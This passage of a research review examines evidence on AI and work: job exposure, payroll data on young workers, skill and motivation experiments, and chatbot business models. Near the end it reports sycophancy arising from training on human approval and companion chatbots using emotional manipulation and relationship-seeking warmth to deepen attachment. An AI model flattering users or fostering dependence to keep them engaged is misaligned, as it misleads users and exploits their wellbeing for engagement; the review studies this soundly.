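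A better check was to repeat the analysis with human ratings only. The results matched those from the model's ratings on six of the seven features that separated exposed from less exposed tasks, but not on whether a task requires new ideas or creativity. The finding that AI reaches creative work therefore depends on a language model's ratings, while the findings about happiness and freedom have more support from human ratings. With only 171 tasks, though, the human-only analysis could easily miss a real difference in creativity.

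The two studies surveyed the same people, so their agreement about what workers value is unsurprising. Their combined findings are worrying because workers most want to hand over pointless tasks, but the tasks AI is likely to affect include many that they enjoy.

The two studies differ more on what AI can do. Workers in Ghia and colleagues' study thought that pointless tasks would need less human involvement, which suggests that AI could easily take them over, while Ranjit and colleagues' patent index points to more satisfying tasks. Neither directly tests AI's abilities, since the workers were guessing and a patent may never become a product anyone uses.

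O'Neill and colleagues found a similar shift across whole occupations. They compared how satisfying and meaningful people found 417 jobs with two estimates of the jobs' exposure to automation. Using an estimate from 2013, before generative AI, they found that jobs that were easier to automate tended to be less satisfying, but with a 2023 estimate this relationship was weaker or even reversed. They conclude that AI now threatens satisfying jobs, such as those of teachers, therapists and senior executives.

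Some of that change may come from the estimates rather than the technology. For 2013, O'Neill and colleagues used Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely computers were to take over a whole occupation. For 2023, they used estimates by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A therapist who could write up her notes in half the time counts as partly exposed by the second standard, even if no machine could treat her patients.

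Ranjit and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt these examples. The tasks they found less exposed depend on emotions and personal contact, and are concentrated in education, healthcare and social services. Teachers' and therapists' paperwork may therefore be highly exposed while the part of the job they value most is relatively safe.

### From exposure to replacement

A job exposed to AI is often far from replaceable. Ranjit and colleagues cite an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that AI combined with other software could substantially speed up most tasks in over 46% of US occupations. The same research found that AI could do only about 1.9% of tasks without human oversight. Eloundou and colleagues had early language models in mind, and today's systems can do much more alone, so 1.9% is probably too low now.

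Even if people keep their tasks, AI may change how they and others see the work. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people in information technology, healthcare and restaurants or bars in early 2024. The technology and healthcare workers expected better working hours but less respect, because they thought outsiders would wrongly assume AI did most of their work. The service workers expected no improvement in hours but thought working with AI would raise their status. Each group had only eight people, and few of the service workers had used AI much, so the interviews are better evidence of what people expect than of what will happen.

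Developers may also misjudge what workers want. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers what traits an AI system should have when helping with the same tasks. The developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. These developers were mostly software and data specialists recruited online, so they may not represent the people who design products at OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that listened to workers could also make a better product, so the pursuit of profit doesn't obviously explain the mismatch.

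What workers say they want is also limited as evidence because Ghia and colleagues asked how much a worker would want AI to do a task for her, but did not consider how her employer might change her pay. A loan officer may gladly let AI process loan applications if she expects to spend the time with customers on the same salary, but she might prefer to keep the boring work if her employer would cut her hours instead. In most workplaces the employer buys the software, and may want to automate a task precisely because it takes up so much of a worker's paid time.

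## Records: what has happened to jobs, pay and the use of AI

Surveys measure what people want or expect. By late 2026, people had been using ChatGPT for four years, so researchers could also use payroll and tax records to see what employers had done.

National figures show little sign of mass replacement of workers. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0% and average hourly pay was 3% higher than a year before (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but they had added an average of 86,000 a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025 and 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 (Hindustan Times, *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls*, 2026).

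A low unemployment rate can mislead because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The US labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, but the number of people outside it who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November. Economists suggested that retirements and tighter immigration might explain the smaller labour force.

These national figures are evidence against a collapse in the demand for labour, but they can't be used to distinguish a modest effect from no effect. The changes in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, for example, would be very hard to separate from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. The figures also don't show how income is divided between workers and owners, since profits can grow faster than pay.

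### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects on smaller groups. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

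Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI and by about 6% in the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

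Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group at the start. Their decline removed about 6% of the group's jobs, and growth in the less exposed occupations added back about 4%. If the less exposed occupations had not grown, the same losses would have produced a gap of 11%.

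Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

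### Interest rates, technology firms and education

The comparison with older workers rules out some possible causes of a gap between occupations, because a slump that made firms cut everyone in an occupation would also reduce the number of 40-year-olds. It does not rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts first-time job seekers much more than people who already have jobs. The *Class of 2026* series from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, identifies a depressed hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' troubles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, where exposed and less exposed jobs take on new entrants at more similar ages.

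Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who call the AI diagnosis flawed, were among those who raised this explanation. To test it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations whose estimated responses to past changes in interest rates were similar. They did the same for remote work and for the share of workers with a college degree.

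The table shows the resulting gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Occupations made comparable in | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
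| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to the gap. This test is imperfect because the sensitivity estimates date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make or build things, so they may not capture how higher rates affected office work in 2022. A slump in the technology sector is not the main explanation either, since excluding technology firms narrowed the gap only slightly and excluding computer occupations left it essentially unchanged.

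Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. It halves the gap, and with all three adjustments we can no longer be confident that there is a gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. If AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, it will harm occupations full of graduates, and comparing those occupations only with one another will hide the harm. But the pandemic disrupted students' education, so employers might have wanted fewer new graduates even without AI. We can't tell from the payroll data alone which explanation is right.

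The exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic they gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they later lost about 30. That left them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked. The fall is therefore unlikely to be just a return to normal after the pandemic boom, but this doesn't show that AI caused it.

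The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the result was compatible with no gap. The two results were close in professional, information and financial services, where both gaps exceeded 20 points, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey to account for immigration.

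Other government records support the general pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker compared industries within states, such as insurance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Accountants and software developers do most of their work on a computer, which is largely why they can work from home and why AI can help them. A study that measures only one of these factors may attribute the other's effect to it.

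Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements from four countries. In each country, the share of new hires going to early-career workers fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026). Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predict this decline about equally well. For an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share fell by around 5 points by 2025. When they put both measures into the same analysis, remote work kept its effect, while AI's shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

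Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners, who learn partly by sitting near people who know the job. Two other studies support this explanation. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), a New York Fed analysis found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

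The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The economist David Deming noted in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from his newsletter Forked Lightning, that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* pointed out that even in September 2023, just 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The immediate drop in hiring that Tucker found is therefore a little hard to attribute to AI, because few firms can have been using it that early. Some employees were probably using chatbots without their firms reporting it, but that is different from a firm deciding it needs fewer juniors.

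Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because online profiles and payrolls cover different people, or because Lambert and Schindler defined juniors by role while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

More persuasive, I would say to a defender of the remote-work explanation, are jobs that people can't do from home.

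Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have to work on site, and AI can do much of their paperwork. Among jobs that must be done on site, too, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI.

The two causes may work together. Deming thinks remote work made it easier for AI to do office work by splitting it into separate digital tasks. If so, an analysis that controls for remote work will also remove some of AI's effect. Remote work remains the better explanation for the decline in 2022, but AI could account for much of the later decline.

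### Graduates and other young people

Public worry has centred on graduates. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent US graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually need a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But employers' hiring plans improved during the school year. In one survey, the typical employer planned in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

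EPI doubts that AI is behind the weakness, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But many exposed jobs, such as customer service, need no degree, which weakens that inference. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a monthly government survey of households, reports that the decline in exposed occupations fell on workers under 30 and on people without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. Unemployment among graduates from those occupations also rose by 0.55 percentage points, so more graduates were finding such jobs and more were losing them.

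### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

All these studies infer AI's effect from what it could do in an occupation. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about whether they used it. They came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The study linked their answers to official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

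Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how the gap between chatbot users and other people changed after ChatGPT's release, so if users already earned more, that doesn't count as an effect of chatbots. They found essentially no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same held for people who used chatbots every day.

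They also found that early-career employment had declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had cut back on young workers no more than other workplaces had. This seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the decline, since an employer who replaces junior workers with AI presumably has to use it.

These records could miss some of AI's effects on jobs. A firm without chatbots might put off hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because rivals that use AI are taking its customers. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also closer to helping them do their jobs than to replacing them. Even where employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied one and provided training, only 28% of workers used one daily. The records also end before AI agents came into wide use.

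### Delegated tasks and lost jobs

Usage records come closer to showing whether AI replaces people's work or helps them with it. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude match conversations to the tasks that make up each occupation. Claude also labels conversations "automative" if the model substitutes for the user's work, "augmentative" if it complements that work, or neither.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the labels with payrolls and found that young people's employment had fallen where automation was common. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of automation, but had no clear relationship with augmentation. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was about 2 points higher where there was more augmentation. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence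 that AI is involved. But people may delegate their most standardised work to AI, and employers could have been cutting that work or sending it abroad anyway.

The first version of the Index covered only chats. Releases from September 2025 to April 2026 also include the programming interface, through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude. Someone normally reads the answer in a chat, but a company's program can process thousands of insurance files with no person involved, so business use is more likely to count as automation. A rise in automation after the change could partly reflect the new data. The link with young people's employment still held, at about 8 points per standard deviation.

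Each label describes an exchange with Claude and doesn't show what happens to the person's job. A clerk who has Claude draft a letter may still have to check it, send it and answer calls about it. Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

If AI can do nearly all of a job's tasks, however, workers may have few other tasks to move to. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. He thinks AI could do 95% of the junior job he held at the council in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and writing on a computer. The other 5% included fetching a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz after a spill.

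Furman does not think AI could replace him as chair, because a chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He attributes the difference to the mix of tasks, not to talent. Similar junior staff at the National Economic Council spend more time running meetings and building coalitions, so he considers them safer. This is one former chair's thought experiment, but it would explain why measures of exposure can be wrong about individual jobs, and why beginners might be the first to notice AI's effects.

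### New tasks and new occupations

AI has created some new work, though the critics expect such work to appear too slowly to make up for what machines take over. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers did not. These workers reviewed AI output, wrote rules for its use or fitted it into their workplace's routines. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of the technology. The new tasks were additions to existing jobs and had not raised pay or hours.

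Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation. Those who did tended to move into better-paid work where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. People often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots probably explain only part of the difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that freelance demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Few translators can switch quickly to machine-learning programming.

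AI has also created work for people who may never use it. US construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Hindustan Times attributes part of the recovery to data centres. Most of the work AI has created this way is in existing trades, and some of it will end when construction is finished.

Entirely new occupations are harder to find, partly because of how researchers classify jobs. The ADP data assign every job title to a list of occupations from 2010, so someone who audits AI systems will appear under an older heading. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that most workers in 2018 held jobs in specialties unknown in 1940, but that estimate covers nearly eighty years. A shortage of visible new occupations after four years is weak evidence of how many there will be. The Danish tasks show that new work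 exists, but not that it is being created as fast as automation removes work, because none of these studies counted lost tasks on the same scale.

### From these records to stronger systems

Human labour is not economically obsolete in a country with 4% unemployment. The records do give the critics some limited support, because employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. AI has probably contributed to this since 2023, because the decline is linked to automated use of AI and the pattern is similar in jobs that people can't do from home. How much AI has contributed is uncertain, and the Danish results are a good reason to keep the estimate low for the period up to 2024.

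We can't tell from these records what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Suppose a job has ten tasks and AI learns to do nine of them. The employer still needs a person for the tenth, and she may be so much more productive that her pay goes up. Anyone studying the records at that point would see a healthy occupation. If AI then learns the tenth task, her pay can fall suddenly, as in Restrepo's model. But AI could equally remain unable to do the tenth task for decades, and the earlier records would look the same in both cases.

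A gap among experienced workers would be more alarming than the present one, since they hold most of the jobs. In the payroll data up to June 2026, exposed workers aged 26 to 30 were about 5 percentage points behind their less exposed peers, a difference that could be due to chance. For those aged 35 to 40, the gap was close to zero.

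## Experiments: what AI does to skill, motivation and autonomy at work

Payroll records can show that a clerk kept her job, but not whether she still understands her work or takes any interest in it. To find out, researchers can give some people an AI tool and compare them with people who do the same work without it. They can't measure alienation as a whole this way, but they can measure four things that correspond to parts of it:

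- skill without the tool, since Marx thought wage labour separated people from their own capacities;
- interest in the task, which is missing in what Seeman called self-estrangement;
- a sense of control, the opposite of powerlessness;
- the feeling that the product is one's own, which is the subjective side of Marx's separation from the product.

An AI tool can improve skill, motivation or autonomy while damaging one of the others. For example, someone might enjoy a task more with AI but learn less from it.

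### Customer-service agents who learned faster

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an early and much-cited study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that was introducing an AI assistant to help them during chats. Some agents got the assistant earlier than others, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. The least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly, according to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026).

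When outages forced agents to work without the assistant, those who had used it still showed signs of having learned from it. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that agents were more likely to stay in their jobs. These findings count against the idea that AI must make work more alienating. But the study covers one company and a system older than ChatGPT, and the order in which agents got the assistant was not random. Acemoglu and colleagues would also call this assistant expertise-levelling, so it might leave experienced agents worse off.

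Later studies are less uniform. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite several in which less experienced workers gained most from AI, but also one in Kenya where AI business advice helped stronger small businesses and hurt weaker ones. In another, consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but lost the ability when they lost the AI. (A 2024 paper on materials scientists, once widely cited for finding that AI made them more productive but less satisfied, is not usable evidence, because MIT has disowned it.)

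### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask for help from an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

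The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

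Both groups said they enjoyed the work, so the AI users had not lost interest even though they learned less. They also rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, which suggests they were partly aware of the difference.

Results varied greatly within the AI group. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
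|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

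The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%. The second figure is close to the 67% average for programmers without AI, as reported by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so the results don't show that AI is harmless to people who ask it good questions. The participants also took the quiz minutes after the task, so it can't show how much they will remember a year later.

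Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested memory over a slightly longer period. They gave computer science students three introductory programming problems to solve with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 of them. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but could answer fewer questions about it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

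Some questions were about details of the code each student had submitted, and people remember less about code they did not write. A student could forget those details and still know how to program. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python, in which AI improved coding performance without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

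*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (November 2026) reports a contrary result. Participants studied pieces of code with or without AI, then answered four questions about each. They scored 3.22 with AI and 3.23 without it, so AI neither helped nor harmed their understanding. Their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with AI and remained longer during the quiz, after the AI was gone. Scores were high in both conditions, so harder questions might have revealed a difference. Participants also had to understand existing code, and an assistant has less opportunity to do that for them than to write a program for them.

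The customer-service agents may have learned more than the programmers because they handled similar problems repeatedly and could compare the assistant's suggestions with how customers reacted. The programmers had one session, and some never had to think about the solution. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of work.

### Doctors who already had the skill

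Experienced workers might also lose skills. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

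Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without it. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the drop. The two groups of patients differed in sex ratio and in how many were sedated. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The paper also does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a seasonal change or an existing trend could explain the result. The review found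 no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The next table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
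|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the study found no lasting learning or loss of skill. This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range extends down to about 23%, which would be a fall, and up to about 31%, which would be a rise. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few procedures in the last phase.

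Both studies may be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish study is more relevant to hospitals that keep the software permanently, because their doctors would be out of practice if it failed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more evidence to confirm the effect and have no established way to prevent it.

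### Interest and control

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments, with 3,562 participants, on what happens when people go from working with AI to working alone. Participants did an ordinary office task, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review, with or without AI, and then did another task on their own. After each task, they rated how interested, bored and in control they felt.

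Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025) reports that AI improved people's work on a first task but not on the next, which they did alone. Their work on that second task was sometimes slightly worse than that of people who had never had AI. After giving up the AI, people felt more in control but also less interested and more bored.

The ratings of control give the critics some support. If people feel more in charge once the AI is gone, they presumably felt less in charge while using it. The drop in interest is harder to interpret. People may find unaided work dull only by contrast with assisted work, in which case AI has not made the assisted task any less enjoyable. But most office workers move between assisted and unaided tasks all day, so a contrast that made the unaided ones duller would still matter. The ratings came straight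 after each task, so they cannot show whether the boredom would last for months or wear off.

Studies of students often find the opposite. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised students' motivation compared with conventional teaching. A good teaching tool makes its user more capable, and people tend to like what they are getting better at. An office tool that writes the whole email gives less of that satisfaction. These findings weaken the claim that AI in general makes people lose interest, but they are weak evidence of how AI affects an office worker whose employer wants the email and does not care whether she learns to write one.

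### Whose work is it?

People consistently feel less ownership of work they produce with AI. Bergh and Vassar's students credited themselves with 45% of their code if they had ChatGPT and 81% if they had web search. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing assistance lowered writers' sense of ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points on the questionnaire's scale. Personalising the assistance raised it by 0.43 points, roughly half of the loss.

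*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that writers can also feel more ownership if the program encourages them to give the AI longer instructions. It describes earlier research in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote and they edited than when they wrote and the AI edited. In an experiment with postcards, people whose message came entirely from AI did not feel it was really theirs, but did not credit the AI as its author either.

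A lower sense of ownership is not always harmful, since a student who says that 45% of the code is hers may be right. Marx was also concerned with who legally owns the product and gains from it, and a clerk's letters belong to her employer whether she or a machine writes them. Bergh and Vassar cite research in which people felt less ownership of AI-assisted poems than of AI-assisted emails, so the loss probably matters most to people who write or design for a living in order to express themselves.

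### The tool or the employer?

The profit motive is to blame for these harms only if it leads developers to build worse tools than they could, or employers to use good tools badly. If every AI tool weakened its users' skills, a charity's staff would suffer as much as a company's.

Developers can reduce some of the harm. Personalisation and longer instructions both increase ownership. Anthropic points out that Claude and ChatGPT already have modes designed to help people learn, so profit-seeking companies are willing to build such features. But longer instructions take longer to write, and customers who judge a tool by its speed may prefer one that asks for less. The number of people who turn on the learning modes at work would be a better test of the market than the fact that the modes exist.

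Employers decide how much freedom workers have in using AI. In the customer-service study, agents could ignore the assistant's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, argues that AI is more likely to support motivation when workers decide how to use it than when employers build it into rigid procedures or use it to evaluate workers. Employers may also respond to faster work by demanding more of it. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest mostly on theory and on comparisons between workplaces that may differ in other ways.

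The more profitable arrangement will sometimes also be better for workers. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared ways of dividing creative work between writers and AI, and found that several of them saved time. But giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could make them less satisfied and their work worse. An employer who cares only about the product would therefore have a reason to keep the writer involved, provided that customers notice the difference in quality.

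Employers have a weaker reason to protect learning, because programmers take their knowledge with them when they leave. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes. Those who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes but scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. Suppose an hour of learning saves three hours of work in later years, but only a quarter of junior programmers stay long enough for the firm to benefit. The firm then gets back an average of 45 minutes for each hour of learning, so it does better to let them delegate to AI, even though the programmers and their next employers would both gain if they learned. The firm could still gain if the programmers accepted lower pay while learning.

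This is the same kind of externality as in the insurance office, and it is the most convincing way to connect these experiments to profit. It is still only an argument, because none of the experiments varied what an employer stood to gain. If AI did cause the Polish result, the harm also doesn't require a profit motive, since a public hospital that bought the software to find more cancers would run the same risk.

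More capable AI would increase the time an employer loses when employees learn by doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin's assistant worked through a chat window, and some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, which may have helped them to think. They expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer instructions. If an agent could finish the two tasks in one minute, a firm whose programmer took 22 minutes to do them herself would lose 21 minutes, instead of 2.5 with the chat assistant.

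## Experiments and usage records: do chatbots separate people from one another?

Critics fear that chatbots will estrange people from one another. A programmer can ask an AI assistant how a piece of code works instead of asking a colleague, and someone who feels lonely can open a chatbot instead of phoning a friend. Unlike alienation from work, this estrangement could also affect people who have no job. Critics blame the profit motive in part, because a company may earn more from a user who keeps talking to its chatbot than from one who logs off to meet friends.

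### How companies earn money from conversation

Chatbot companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. Advertising rewards them for keeping users talking longer. Suppose an hour of chat costs a company 4 cents in computing and brings in 10 cents from advertisers, so that it gains 6 cents for every extra hour. If a user instead pays $20 a month for unlimited use, an extra hour still costs the company 4 cents but brings in nothing unless it makes her more likely to renew, so the company benefits from whatever keeps her from cancelling.

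*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and every app except Flourish, a mental wellness app, sold premium features. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, a general assistant, and in January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements for US users of the free and cheapest paid versions. In February, Anthropic said that its own assistant, Claude, would not carry advertisements.

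Companies also use people's approval to train their models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe the usual method. Developers collect people's judgements of a chatbot's replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, the chatbot will tend to tell them so. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Developers now add other kinds of training, but human feedback remains central.

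*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep liking what they first like in a chatbot. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions, which the researchers had made more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting the model's internal activity. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user.

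In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions and felt sadder when conversations ended. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

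A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. The developer might still profit, because people can keep paying for a subscription they enjoy less. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on the researchers' scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

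### Two weeks without AI

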